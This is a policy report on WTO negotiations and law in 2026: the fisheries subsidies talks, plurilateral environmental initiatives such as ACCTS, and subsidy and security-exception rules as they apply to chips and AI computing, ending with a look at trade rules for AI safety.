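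China may find the draft fairly easy to accept. Shi says China has been shrinking its domestic fleet while sending newer and more capable vessels to distant waters. He argues that it could meet a demand for lower subsidies by cutting support for boats it already wants to retire, without cutting support for the distant-water fleet. An international rule could even help Beijing push the domestic cuts through.

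The draft would let the European Union subsidize fishing on managed stocks, as it wanted in 2022. The EU's case is strong where catch limits already protect the fish, but weaker for European boats abroad, where protection depends on limits that other governments set and may be unable to enforce. Kanth's sources, nearly all anonymous critics of the draft, say the wording on distant fleets gives China and the EU a carve-out. "Carve-out" is an overstatement because both would still have to pass the stricter test, but they would not have to end the subsidies.

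### African and Pacific states

Most African and Pacific members would have few duties under the draft. Kanth describes the 0.8 per cent exemption as a concession mainly to the African, Caribbean and Pacific group, and many African members are least-developed countries. Their interest is in limiting the foreign fleets that fish off their coasts. A government that spends little on its own boats gains if Northland has to stop subsidising the trawlers just offshore.

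This gives them a reason to accept a weak text, because it would still limit others while requiring almost nothing of them. Countries about to leave the least-developed category are in a less comfortable position. An official from one least-developed country told Kanth that leaving the length of their transition blank invited hard bargaining and "divide-and-rule".

The Pacific islands have the most at stake. According to an op-ed in *The Maritime Executive*, their exporters account for over half of the world's tuna catch, partly by selling fishing rights, and locally based tuna vessels employ around 26,000 people. The op-ed estimates that IUU fishing costs the region $333 million a year and attributes most violations to licensed industrial vessels that under-report catches or break the terms of their licences. The 2022 Agreement already covers those offences if a government makes a finding.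 The second phase would also require foreign governments to justify their subsidies even when no violation has been found.

Not all Pacific campaigners want this deal. Wolfenden, of the Pacific Network on Globalisation, wrote in October 2024 that the text effectively absolved the biggest subsidizers of any commitments. In 2026 he backed Indonesia's request to settle the legal questions first. He is right that the draft does not guarantee a cut in any member's total subsidies. But if members hold out for a stronger deal, as he advises, the existing bans may expire before they get one.

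### Yaoundé and the Fish Weeks of 2026

At Yaoundé in March 2026, ministers agreed to continue negotiating "with a view to making recommendations" to the next ministerial conference, probably in 2028. Hopewell called this "kicking the can down the road". Ministers promised only recommendations, although Mongabay describes the decision as a pledge to finish by mid-2028.

The new chair, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, began with seminars. In May, former chairs explained how the talks had reached this point, and on 2 July Indonesia presented its views on the law of the sea. Ramsammy then planned three "Fish Weeks" of meetings in Geneva. According to the WTO, he told members that this was "not the moment for decision-making".

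At the September meetings, he asked members which parts of the work since 2022 they could still build on. He had to ask because the United States had rejected the whole draft as a starting point. In the week of 2–6 November, members discussed the main ban, distant-water fishing and special treatment, and Sri Lanka and Norway organized a practical session on how the rules would work. According to Trade β Blog, members were unlikely to have changed their positions. Okonjo-Iweala told them that they had "performed a miracle" in 2022 and could find a way to perform another.

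Ramsammy had intended to hold one more Fish Week before the end of the year, but in early November he had not set dates because some members wanted more time. The WTO has numbered the weeks inconsistently. In its July notice it called the September week the first, but in its account of a 30 November meeting it called the September and November weeks the second and third.

At that meeting of the Trade Negotiations Committee, which oversees all WTO negotiations, Okonjo-Iweala said that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive talks. Ramsammy was more hopeful about his own area, saying that members were better placed than at the start of the year and that he would try to start negotiations on a text as early as possible in 2027 (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)).

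Chairs of stalled talks usually report progress, and Ramsammy cited better discussions but no concessions. Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, had been blunter in October, telling the same committee, "Are we optimistic? If I'm honest, not really," according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

Ramsammy expects subsidies for distant-water fleets to take up much of the negotiations in 2027. A tougher rule on these subsidies is one of the few changes that could appeal to India, Indonesia and the Pacific islands all together. China and the European Union would have to make the concessions, and neither has had to defend the current wording while the United States, India and Indonesia were blocking the draft. If the 2028 conference also fails, members will have little more than a year before the 2022 Agreement expires.

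## Environmental initiatives among groups of WTO members since 2017

The fisheries rules need the consent of all WTO members, but members have increasingly discussed other environmental subjects in smaller groups that any member may join. Three of these groups meet at the WTO. One covers trade and sustainability in general, another covers plastics, and the third covers fossil fuel subsidies. They compare national policies and publish non-binding recommendations. Separately, Costa Rica, Iceland, New Zealand and Switzerland signed a binding treaty in November 2024, but there is no sign that it had taken effect by late 2026.

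| Initiative | Began | Members | What it issued around the March 2026 conference | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and Environmental Sustainability Structured Discussions (TESSD) | November 2020 | 79 | A statement, a five-year report and papers from four working groups | No |
| Dialogue on Plastics Pollution | November 2020 | 83 | A statement and a package of technical papers | No |
| Fossil Fuel Subsidy Reform | December 2017 | 48 | A joint ministerial statement | No |
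| Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS) | Talks in September 2019, signed November 2024 | 4 | An invitation to other members to join | Yes, once in force |

### How a TESSD working group spends its time

The Trade and Environmental Sustainability Structured Discussions (TESSD), led by Canada and Costa Rica, took up environmental goods four years after ministers failed to agree on a list of them. Its four working groups cover trade-related climate measures, environmental goods and services, the circular economy, and subsidies, but do not negotiate tariffs.

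The work on goods and services for sustainable agriculture illustrates how the groups operate. The working group started from an environmental purpose and discussed which goods and services might serve it, whereas negotiators of the Environmental Goods Agreement argued over which customs codes should get a zero tariff. When members held technical discussions on the subject in late October 2025, they already had draft papers for the next ministerial conference. SUFE's *TESSD* (2025), a copy of the WTO's account, reports that co-convener Ana Lizano of Costa Rica described the meeting's main aim as "stabilizing" those drafts.

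World Trade Scanner's *MC14 Environmental Sustainability Package Nears Completion as Participants Put Final Touches* (2026) reports that members met again on 28 January 2026 to finish the package. They planned a survey to decide what to work on after the ministerial conference. On 19 March, a week before ministers met in Yaoundé, they published the papers. Ronald Saborío, another Costa Rican co-convener, hoped the papers would serve as "both a reference and a source of inspiration", according to SUFE.

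The end product was a paper. A farmer who imports a drip-irrigation kit pays the same tariff as before, and no government has promised to change it. The paper may still help an official who wants to cut the tariff decide which products to include, but that official would have to persuade the finance ministry without a trade deal to offer in return.

The package is also weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the ministerial statement and the five-year report come from the co-convenors, not the 79 members. This avoids a negotiation over each sentence, but it also means that no government has to defend the text.

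IEEP's *GTN newsletter 25* lists a paper by another working group that compiles and maps trade-related climate policies. It may be the most practical of the papers. A steel exporter facing different carbon rules in different markets could use such a map, and so could a government designing its own rules. In June 2026 WTO members launched a separate initiative on the transparency of trade and climate measures, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Launch New Trade and Climate Transparency Initiative* (2026). The subjects overlap, but it isn't clear that the mapping led to the initiative.

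After five years of talks, participants said in March that they were ready to move on to "concrete actions" (Bahamas Trade Info, *Participants launch MC14 environmental sustainability package, chart new phase of action*, 2026).

### Plastics

The plastics dialogue is the largest of the groups, with half the WTO's members. Its coordinators are Australia, Barbados, China, Ecuador, Fiji and Morocco, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *Dialogue on Plastics Pollution (DPP)*. China's role matters because the country makes more plastic than any other.

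SUFE's *Plastics Dialogue coordinators issue MC14 ministerial statement, technical outcome package* puts the participants' share of world plastics trade at almost 90 per cent. The Information Technology Agreement needed about the same share of trade in its own products before its tariff cuts could begin, so a shortage of participants can't explain why the dialogue has no binding rules. But joining a discussion requires almost nothing of a government, and many participants might leave if the dialogue began to draft limits on their factories' exports.

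For the Abu Dhabi conference in 2024, the coordinators prepared a statement with six actions, beginning with better information about trade in items such as single-use plastics. Governments lack this information. For example, a customs service records a crate of telephones as telephones, with no separate figure for the plastic film around them. The coordinators attached lists of examples to the actions, but a WTO press note describes these as policies that members were already pursuing. The lists can show governments what others have tried, but they are not evidence that the dialogue changed anyone's policy.

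The next documents were about as cautious. A draft statement from November 2025 endorsed five "technical outcomes", and participants hoped to have voluntary guidelines on environmentally harmful plastics trade ready by March. They left "concrete, pragmatic, and effective outcomes" for the following conference, which will probably be in 2028 (Fortnam, *WTO plastics group eyes voluntary guidelines by MC14, final outcomes by MC15*, 2025). The coordinators kept revising the non-binding text to reflect members' views until 6 March 2026, about four months after the draft, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Coordinators of Plastics Dialogue ready ministerial statement and other outcomes for MC14* (2026).

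### Fossil fuel subsidies

New Zealand coordinates the group on fossil fuel subsidies, the oldest of the three. A dozen members issued the group's first statement at the Buenos Aires conference in December 2017. Fossil fuel subsidies pose the same difficulty as those in the fisheries talks, because cheaper diesel raises emissions whether or not a foreign competitor loses sales.

GTR's *WTO advances fossil fuel subsidy reform plans* describes a three-part plan that the group announced in Abu Dhabi. Members would make subsidies more transparent, find ways to withdraw the temporary support that many governments introduced during the 2022 energy crisis, and identify the most damaging subsidies. Planning to withdraw the temporary support is sensible because emergency aid for fuel bills is popular and hard to end.

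Two years later the group was still gathering information. At a meeting in February 2026 the WTO's secretariat presented an overview of subsidies to steel, aluminium, cement, chemicals and plastics. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Discuss New Approaches, Share Experiences on Reforming Fossil Fuel Subsidies* (2026) lists overcapacity and distorted markets among the harms the secretariat highlighted. Highlighting these harms may widen support for reform, since a government that cares little about another country's emissions may still object to its subsidized steel. Participants also heard that reforming subsidies in stages had worked in some G20 countries.

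On the opening day in Yaoundé, the 48 members issued a joint statement reviewing this work and outlining areas for more of it, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14*.

The fossil fuel subsidy reform group has barely grown since 2022. WTO Plurilaterals' *Fossil Fuel Subsidy Reform (FFSR)* lists 47 members that signed a declaration drafted for that year's conference, 27 of which are the European Union and its member states. The United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia did not sign. India did not sign either, although it has argued for years that the fisheries rules should cover general fuel subsidies. Taiwan signed the first statement but not this one. The group had 48 members by 2024 and still had 48 in 2026.

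### A treaty among four small economies

Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, launched the ACCTS talks in New York in September 2019 with the leaders of Fiji, Iceland and Norway and a Costa Rican vice minister. Switzerland joined in January 2020, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *Timeline and history of ACCTS*. The negotiators finished in July 2024, and ministers signed on 15 November.

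Fiji and Norway did not sign. Norway produces a lot of oil and gas, which may have made the subsidy chapter awkward for it, although it had signed the 2022 declaration in favour of reforming fossil fuel subsidies.

According to *ACCTS*, a summary by the Swiss economic-affairs secretariat (SECO), the treaty sits outside the WTO's legal framework and has its own arbitration procedure. The four governments therefore needed nobody else's consent, but they also could not count on the WTO's committees or panels to enforce the treaty.

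The parties will remove tariffs on 360 products, including equipment for environmental protection, renewable energy, energy efficiency and the circular economy, and open up 114 kinds of service. The trade-law blog post *Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS)* (2024) notes that the treaty also has a general definition of environmental goods. The 18 participants in the failed tariff talks never agreed on such a definition.

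Agreement was easier for these four countries because they make few of the same things. None had a bicycle industry like Europe's to protect or gas turbines to sell. They did have export interests, however. MFAT's *ACCTS text and resources* lists the New Zealand government's announcement of the deal, headlined "NZ wood and wool to benefit through new trade deal". India had earlier sought similar treatment for jute and coir, without success.

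The tariff cuts should also reach exporters outside the group. WTO rules let countries in a free-trade agreement limit tariff cuts to one another only if the agreement covers substantially all the trade between them, and a list of 360 products does not. The treaty must therefore leave most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment in place to be "fully consistent with WTO rules", as the four ministers say it is.

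If one of the four charged 5 per cent on a listed product and imported $1 million of it a year from its treaty partners and $9 million from everyone else, abolishing the tariff would cost it $500,000 a year. Of that, $450,000 would be revenue on goods from countries that had promised nothing in return. The larger participants in the 2016 talks wanted a critical mass to limit this kind of loss. Four small economies with low tariffs can afford to ignore it, and Switzerland had less revenue to lose than most because it had abolished its tariffs on industrial goods in January 2024.

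A country outside the treaty would still have weaker rights than a party. If New Zealand brought back a tariff on a listed product, Switzerland could go to arbitration under the treaty. Viet Nam, which is not a party, could complain at the WTO only if the new tariff exceeded New Zealand's bound rate or treated Viet Nam worse than others. Under the Information Technology Agreement, by contrast, every WTO member could enforce the zero tariffs.

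The treaty is more original on fossil fuel subsidies. It defines fossil fuels with two lists, one of goods and one of energy products, and lists the subsidies it prohibits in a further annex. Each party also has its own schedule of commitments. SECO describes a ban on particularly harmful subsidies, including those for producing coal, oil and gas, caps on new subsidies, and a freeze on existing ones. On that description, a government could not pay a company to open a coal mine. It could probably keep an old tax break on farm diesel that isn't on the prohibited list, but could not increase it.

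Listing the subsidies covered is the bottom-up method from the early fisheries talks, so a new kind of subsidy could fall outside the list. Regular reviews let the parties update their rules, which should be easier with four governments than with the WTO's 166 members.

The ban on production subsidies has little effect on the countries that wrote it, because Costa Rica, Iceland and Switzerland produce practically no coal, oil or gas. Only New Zealand has an industry for it to restrict. The limits on subsidies for using fuel probably matter more to the other three. The chapter shows that governments can specify which fossil fuel subsidies to ban, but it gives little indication of whether a large oil producer would accept the list.

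**Eco-labels.** The parties agreed on 13 guidelines for environmental labelling schemes, which remain voluntary. The guidelines are meant to make labels more reliable and discourage greenwashing, or false claims that a product is green. They address the problem that a shopper who sees a leaf printed on a bottle of detergent can't tell who awarded it or for what.

### Two years of ratification

New Zealand ratified the treaty on 1 July 2025, and Iceland had done so by the Yaoundé conference. MFAT's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026) welcomes both ratifications and invites other WTO members to join once the treaty is in force.

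The Swiss government sent the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability to parliament in February 2025, and the lower house approved it that autumn. An upper-house committee then wanted a public consultation first, according to the Swiss small-business association's submission, *Vernehmlassungsantwort* (sgv-usam, 2026). The farmers' union had objected that the government skipped consultation, which it calls an important check in *Abkommen über Klimawandel, Handel und Nachhaltigkeit* (SBV, 2026). The consultation ended with broad support for ratifying the agreement, according to a government release of 9 September 2026 cited in *Suisse* (Ziegler, 2026).

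A majority of the Costa Rican legislature's foreign-trade committee recommended approval in November 2025 (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Dictamen afirmativo de mayoría* (2025)). The full assembly does not appear to have voted since.

Treaties that do not need WTO consensus can also be slow to ratify. This one has only four signatories, but Switzerland had only just finished consulting the public nearly 22 months after signing it.

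### Preparation or substitute?

Supporters see these groups as places to develop future rules. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in *Trade Tools for Climate Action*, argues that new rules tend to come from small groups of states and that their experiments can inform larger efforts. One precedent is the Information Technology Agreement, which has grown from 29 participants to 83, counting EU member states separately.

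ACCTS is the best evidence for this view. All four signatories also belong to the fossil fuel subsidy group, and they accepted treaty obligations on a subject that the group only discusses. But the treaty talks began in 2019, when the group had done little more than issue a statement. The four seem to have acted because they already agreed with one another, and it is hard to say that the group's later studies and meetings contributed much.

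New members are weaker evidence, because joining commits a government to nothing and shows interest at most. The plastics dialogue grew from 78 members to 83 in the two years to March 2026, and Guatemala and Thailand each joined a group in 2025. The subsidy group, which works on a subject that threatens payments finance ministries and voters care about, stopped growing. ACCTS can't admit anyone until it takes effect, and two of the five countries that launched it have left.

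No government seems to be on record as having changed a tariff, a subsidy or a plastics law and credited the discussions in any of the three WTO groups. That doesn't prove the discussions prompted no changes, because an official who borrows an idea from a meeting in Geneva has no reason to announce it. Still, if the groups were preparing rules, supporters should be able to point to a few such changes after five years or more.

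The groups also have little reason to draft binding texts for the WTO. In Yaoundé, India alone kept an investment agreement among 129 members out of the WTO's rulebook, according to IISD. The sponsors of a plastics agreement know that it could also be blocked after years of work.

So far, the critics' reading fits the three WTO groups better. The groups mostly substitute for rules that members would not accept. They are probably worth their modest running cost, because officials who have spent years comparing policies would be better prepared to negotiate rules if the politics changed. ACCTS does contain rules, and other governments could copy its list of prohibited subsidies without joining, though none appears to have done so yet.

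Governments evidently find the format attractive. Ministers in Yaoundé left agriculture unresolved, and 12 members, including Australia, Brazil and Switzerland, set up a dialogue on emerging agricultural trade issues. BLW's *Statement establishing a Dialogue on Emerging Agricultural Trade Issues* (2026), a Swiss government release, says the dialogue is expected to "build trust and foster mutual understanding".

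## WTO subsidy rules and state support for chips and AI computing

Governments can already challenge one another's subsidies for making chips under the SCM Agreement, because chips are goods. But the agreement allows most grants for building chip factories, and it doesn't apply to the computing power that AI companies rent from data centres.

### Prohibited, actionable and formerly permitted subsidies

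The agreement prohibits subsidies tied to exports or to the use of domestic goods. A complainant has to prove that a subsidy is tied in one of these ways, but not that anyone lost business.

Most other subsidies are "actionable", which means that governments may pay them unless they harm another member, according to antidumping.vn's *Agreement on Subsidies and countervailing measures*. The harm can be injury to a competing industry, the loss of benefits that a member expected from a tariff cut, or "serious prejudice", such as sales lost in a third country.

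Suppose Northland, the invented country from earlier examples, pays $3 billion towards a memory-chip factory. If the factory must buy Northland's silicon wafers to get the money, the subsidy is prohibited. If it only has to be in Northland, the subsidy is actionable, and Southland would have to prove that the subsidy hurt its chipmaker. This is hard to prove for memory chips, because prices often collapse simply because producers have built too much capacity. The agreement once helped complainants by presuming serious prejudice if a subsidy exceeded 5 per cent of a product's value, but that presumption expired at the end of 1999.

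The class of permitted subsidies, which lapsed at the same time, covered aid for up to 75 per cent of the cost of industrial research and up to 20 per cent of the cost of adapting to new environmental rules. It would have protected aid to a chip-research institute but not to a chip factory. According to Naidu, the African Group wants to bring the class back with higher ceilings. Naidu would also add a protected category for developing countries' local-content rules.

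Under these tests, a panel would consider whether a competitor lost sales, not how the chips were used. It would treat Northland's $3 billion the same way whether the chips went into washing machines or into a data centre training an AI model that could attack power grids. It could also rule against a grant for making AI chips more secure if the grant helped one producer undercut another.

### Why the remedies come late

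A government that loses a case must withdraw a prohibited subsidy without delay, but it has six months to withdraw an actionable one or remove the harm.

A country that imports subsidized chips can instead investigate the subsidy and charge a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets it. This is usually faster, but it protects only producers in the importing country's market. A duty on memory chips also generally doesn't apply to chips that arrive soldered into a phone.

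These remedies do not make up for past harm. A chipmaker that lost $2 billion in sales before the ruling gets none of it back, and the subsidized company normally keeps what it has received. In one exception, a panel told Australia in 2000 to recover a grant to a maker of car-seat leather. The United States, which had won the case, hadn't asked for full repayment. Other governments disliked the ruling, and later panels have not followed it.

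Suppose Northland gives a chipmaker $7 billion for equipment that will last seven years, a benefit of roughly $1 billion a year. The factory opens at the start of 2028, and Southland files a complaint in 2030 and wins at the end of 2033. By then, the chipmaker has had six-sevenths of the benefit. Southland's case takes three or four years, which would not be slow for a dispute over an actionable subsidy. The United States complained about European support for Airbus in October 2004 and got permission to retaliate in October 2019.

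Even easy cases take time. In March 2024, China complained about the American clean-energy tax credits mentioned earlier, which come from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The United States did not contest that the credits broke the rules, yet the panel did not rule until 30 January 2026. The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026) reports that the panel gave the United States until 1 October 2026 to withdraw the credits. That deadline was more than four years after the law took effect, and it lost its legal force when the United States appealed.

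### Which chip programmes could fail?

The table lists announced budgets or terms, and governments may have paid out much less.

| Programme | Support | Likely problem under WTO rules |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act (2022) | $39 billion for manufacturing incentives; a tax credit of 35% on chip factories, raised from 25% in 2025 | Actionable if it harms foreign chipmakers |
| US stake in Intel (2025) | $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the company | Actionable, but only if private investors would have paid less |
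| China's national chip fund, third phase (2024) | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) | Actionable if it invests on generous terms and causes harm |
| Chinese local power discounts (2025) | Reportedly up to half off the bills of data centres that use domestic chips | Prohibited, because of the condition |
| EU Chips Act (2023) | A target of €43 billion in public and private investment | Actionable |
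| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | A €20 billion fund for up to five very large computing centres | No subsidy rules for the computing service |
| India Semiconductor Mission (2021) | 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion), covering up to half the cost of a factory | Actionable |
| IndiaAI Mission (2024) | 104 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion), partly for discounted computing | No subsidy rules for the computing service |

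The CHIPS Act pays companies to build factories in the United States. WTO rules let a government reserve production subsidies for producers on its own territory, and the main grants and the tax credit don't depend on using American machines or materials, so they probably aren't prohibited. A 35 per cent credit on a $20 billion factory would be worth $7 billion if all the costs qualified. Even with a subsidy that large, a complainant would have to show its effect on chip prices or sales, which is harder when many of the factories are new or unfinished.

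The purchase of Intel shares is probably easier to defend than a grant, though it looks like a more dramatic intervention. The definition of a subsidy reprinted in the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods* includes equity infusions, meaning purchases of new shares. Such a purchase confers a benefit only if private investors would not have made it on the same terms. The government paid $20.47 a share in August 2025, days after the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to pay $23. It used money it had already awarded to Intel as grants, so taxpayers got shares for money they had been about to give away. Intel's earlier grants and its tax credits would remain open to challenge.

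The same investor test applies to China's national chip fund, but the result may be less favourable. Few private investors would back a loss-making chipmaker for a decade because the country wanted its own supply. A complainant would also have to show that the investor was a government or a "public body". The Appellate Body ruled in 2011 that state ownership alone isn't enough; the body must exercise governmental authority. That should be fairly easy to show for a fund created to carry out a national plan, but harder for the state-owned banks that invest alongside it.

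The Chinese power discounts would be the most vulnerable to a WTO challenge. According to press reports from November 2025, several provinces cut electricity bills for large data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign chips such as Nvidia's. If so, the subsidy depends on using domestic goods. It would not matter that a data centre sells a service, because the condition concerns the chips it buys. SIA (2025), a submission by the American chip industry's lobby group, alleges that central, provincial and local governments in China all impose domestic-chip requirements.

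A complainant would still need proof of the terms, and local governments may never have published them. The main WTO rules on equal treatment exempt government procurement, so China could also argue that some of the data centres were buying chips for the government's own use. The United States would be an awkward complainant because it would be objecting that China discourages purchases of AI chips, while it restricts their sale to China and forbids the sale of its most advanced ones.

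Europe's and India's factory grants raise much the same issue as America's, because they could become prohibited if officials added conditions on where companies buy their equipment. Such conditions are spreading in other industries. Naidu points to the European Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act of March 2026, which would attach "Made in EU" requirements to some public support. China raised the proposal in a WTO committee the following month. If Europe's gigafactories had to use European processors to get public money, they would have the same legal problem as the Chinese data centres.

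### How much support do chip firms receive?

A 2019 OECD study estimated that 21 large semiconductor companies received more than $50 billion in government support between 2014 and 2018. The total includes grants, tax breaks, cheap loans and shares bought on generous terms. Support exceeded 30 per cent of revenue for two Chinese firms, SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup.

Researchers estimate the support a government gives through share purchases by comparing the company's returns with those private investors would normally require. If a state fund invests $1 billion in a chipmaker and accepts a return of 2 per cent when private investors would require 10, the support is worth about $80 million a year. This method can reveal support that does not appear in any government budget. It can also make an unlucky investment look like a subsidy, because private investors sometimes earn only 2 per cent too.

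The study covers a period before the CHIPS Act and most of the Chinese fund's later spending, so the current figures must be much higher. A panel can't determine from it whether a subsidy was unlawful, but a government preparing a case would find it more useful than the official notifications, since many governments report their subsidies late or not at all. High totals are not themselves a violation because, as Naidu notes, the rules don't limit a government's overall spending.

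### Rented computing is a service

Few AI developers own all the chips they use, and many rent computing time from cloud companies. The WTO treats this rental as trade in services. Article XV of the 1995 General Agreement on Trade in Services recognizes that subsidies can distort such trade and requires members to negotiate rules on them. Members have discussed the subject since the 1990s but have not agreed on any rules.

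Suppose Northland spends $500 million a year paying half the computing bills of AI start-ups that use data centres in Northland. A data-centre company in Southland loses $100 million a year in contracts. If the lost business had been in chips, Southland could have tried to prove serious prejudice. For computing, it can ask for consultations, and Northland must give the request "sympathetic consideration". Southland can't charge a countervailing duty, because nothing passes through customs.

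The services agreement does limit discrimination. If Northland has promised equal treatment for foreign suppliers of computer services, it generally can't deny the subsidy to a Southland company that runs a data centre in Northland. But many governments exempted subsidies from these promises, and equal treatment doesn't require Northland to pay for computing done abroad.

The goods rules still apply to some AI spending. They cover subsidies for making servers and conditions that require data centres to use domestic chips. A carmaker might also use subsidized computing to design cars for export, although an investigator would struggle to work out how much of the subsidy to attribute to each car.

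Governments can therefore choose the form of support that is hardest to challenge at the WTO. A finance ministry that wants to help an AI developer could subsidize a local chip factory or pay the developer's cloud bills. Paying the bills might well help the developer more, and it is much less likely to draw a complaint.

### Chip disputes, from Korean memory to Indian solar panels

The most important chip cases concerned Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips whose banks rescued it from its debts in 2001 and 2002. The United States, the European Union and Japan concluded that the Korean government was behind the rescue and imposed countervailing duties of 44.29, 34.8 and 27.2 per cent respectively. Korea challenged all three at the WTO.

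A loan from a private bank can count as a subsidy if a government "entrusts or directs" the bank to make it. Governments rarely leave a written order, so the American investigators relied on many pieces of circumstantial evidence. A panel examined these largely one by one and found them insufficient. In June 2005 the Appellate Body overturned that finding because the panel should have considered the evidence as a whole. It also said that government encouragement alone isn't enough. The ruling would help a country challenging state-directed bank lending to Chinese chipmakers today, but that country would still need to show more than praise for the industry in a five-year plan.

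Japan lost an important part of its case in 2007. Japan itself had calculated that the benefit of the first rescue lasted five years and ended before the duty took effect in January 2006. The Appellate Body agreed that Japan could not offset a benefit that no longer existed. Japan later cut the duty to 9.1 per cent.

An earlier dispute ended much faster. The United States complained in March 2004 that China refunded value-added tax to companies producing chips there. By October China had agreed to end the refunds, according to the American list *WTO Cases Brought by the United States against China*. China had been a WTO member for less than three years and its chip industry was small, so it had far less to lose by giving way than it would now.

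In December 2022 China challenged American export controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment at the WTO, relying partly on the rule against discriminating between trading partners. China's commerce ministry called the complaint "a necessary way to address our concerns", according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. USTR lists the case as pending, and China does not appear to have asked for a panel. A ruling would have limited use, because the United States could appeal it to the Appellate Body, which has no members. China also restricts exports of minerals used in electronics, so it may not want a panel to set narrow limits on when governments can restrict exports.

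China's complaint about the Inflation Reduction Act is more relevant to subsidies for computing. China challenged a bonus added to the tax credits for renewable power, not the basic credits themselves. The bonus, generally 10 percentage points, was for projects that used only American structural steel and iron and met a minimum share of American components, which rose from 40 per cent to 55 per cent.

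The United States argued that the bonus protected public morals against Chinese forced labour, theft and unfair competition. The panel accepted the first two as moral concerns, but found that the bonus was not designed to address them. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) explains that a project built with Chinese steel could still claim the basic credit, while steel from American allies did not count towards the bonus. The panel also noted Chinese evidence that the United States itself pursues dominance in AI and seeks to lead in semiconductors, partly through the CHIPS Act. This made it harder to believe that Americans consider all such state intervention immoral.

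The panel used the CHIPS Act as evidence about American attitudes and did not rule on its grants, so that reasoning does not make the Act unlawful. No government seems to have brought a WTO case against the grants, perhaps because most governments that could afford the litigation subsidize chips themselves.

The newer cases challenge the conditions attached to subsidies rather than the spending itself. In February 2026 the WTO set up a panel to examine India's incentives for batteries and vehicles, which China says favour domestic goods (EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026)). A second panel against India followed in June. The tariff part of that case covers semiconductor devices and the machines used to make them (Nandi (2025), *China complains against India at WTO over IT goods tariff, solar scheme*), while the subsidy part concerns solar panels.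 India denies breaking the rules and said it was strange that a country estimated to control more than 80 per cent of the value chain for solar modules should object to others building an industry (EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures*).

### The national-security exception

Chips have military uses, so a government accused of breaking WTO rules over them is likely to plead national security. Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances. These include supplying a military establishment and a "war or other emergency in international relations".

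A WTO panel first interpreted the security exception in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia argued that it alone could judge whether the exception applied. The panel disagreed and decided for itself that the conflict between the two countries was an emergency. Beyond that, Russia only had to state its security interests in good faith, and its restrictions had to be a plausible way to protect them. The panel found that Russia met both requirements and ruled in its favor.

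Galbraith and Wu think the failure of the public-morals defence may encourage governments to use the security exception in Article XXI instead. That exception would suit export controls on AI chips fairly well, because a government can point to a foreign army that might use the chips. A subsidy for ordinary laptop chips would be harder to justify. The SCM Agreement also has no security exception of its own, and lawyers disagree about whether Article XXI can excuse a subsidy that the agreement prohibits.

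The United States rejects this kind of review altogether. WTO panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs partly because they found no emergency in international relations. USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) calls such litigation "futile" because no government would withdraw a measure it considered essential to its security. It proposes an official interpretation that would let each member decide whether its action is necessary and whether the required circumstances exist. Under the WTO's founding treaty, three-quarters of members must support an interpretation, though in practice they would probably seek consensus.

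The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024, but it would have let injured countries bring a "non-violation" claim, which seeks compensation for lost trade without a ruling that the measure is illegal. If an American chip control cost Southland $500 million a year in exports, Southland could seek tariff cuts on its other exports while the control stayed in place. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports this remedy, since the passage on security in that administration's new paper does not mention it.

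Naidu objects that only governments with enough geopolitical power could use a fully self-judging exception. Any member could formally invoke it, but a small country that blocked American chips for security reasons would have more to fear from retaliation than the United States would if it blocked that country's chips. The American paper is right that an adverse ruling rarely changes a large country's security policy. But under its proposal, a panel could not reject even an implausible claim. If Northland said that subsidizing games consoles was essential to its security, the panel could only note the claim in its report.

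## Whether the WTO could host rules on AI safety

WTO rules on chips and computing limit what governments may do for their own industries, but they don't require anyone to build an AI system safely. Advocates of international safety rules have still looked to trade law, because governments and companies fear losing access to foreign markets. Advocates could use technical standards, trade bans or clauses in digital-trade agreements. The fisheries agreement suggests another option, which is to cut off subsidies to developers that break safety rules.

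The WTO has treated AI mainly as an economic question. Its *World Trade Report 2025* examines how AI and trade could support inclusive growth. According to eTrade for all, the report estimates that world GDP could rise by 12 to 13 per cent, and that trade in the goods AI depends on, such as semiconductors and raw materials, came to $2.3 trillion in 2023. DevelopmentAid's *Artificial intelligence could transform world trade with right policies, report* adds that restrictions on AI-related goods rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024. A trade official would see most of these restrictions as barriers to remove, but a safety regulator might want to keep some of them.

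### Safety standards as trade rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) covers product regulations, standards and the tests that show whether a product meets them. A government may regulate for safety, but it must not restrict trade more than necessary. If a relevant international standard exists, the government must normally base its rules on it. A safety regulation that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

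Suppose an international standards body publishes a test of whether a household robot refuses dangerous commands. If Southland, one of the invented countries from earlier examples, admits only robots that pass, Northland would have trouble challenging the rule. If Southland instead requires a test of its own that only its laboratories can run, at $2 million a robot, Northland could argue that the international test would have been enough.

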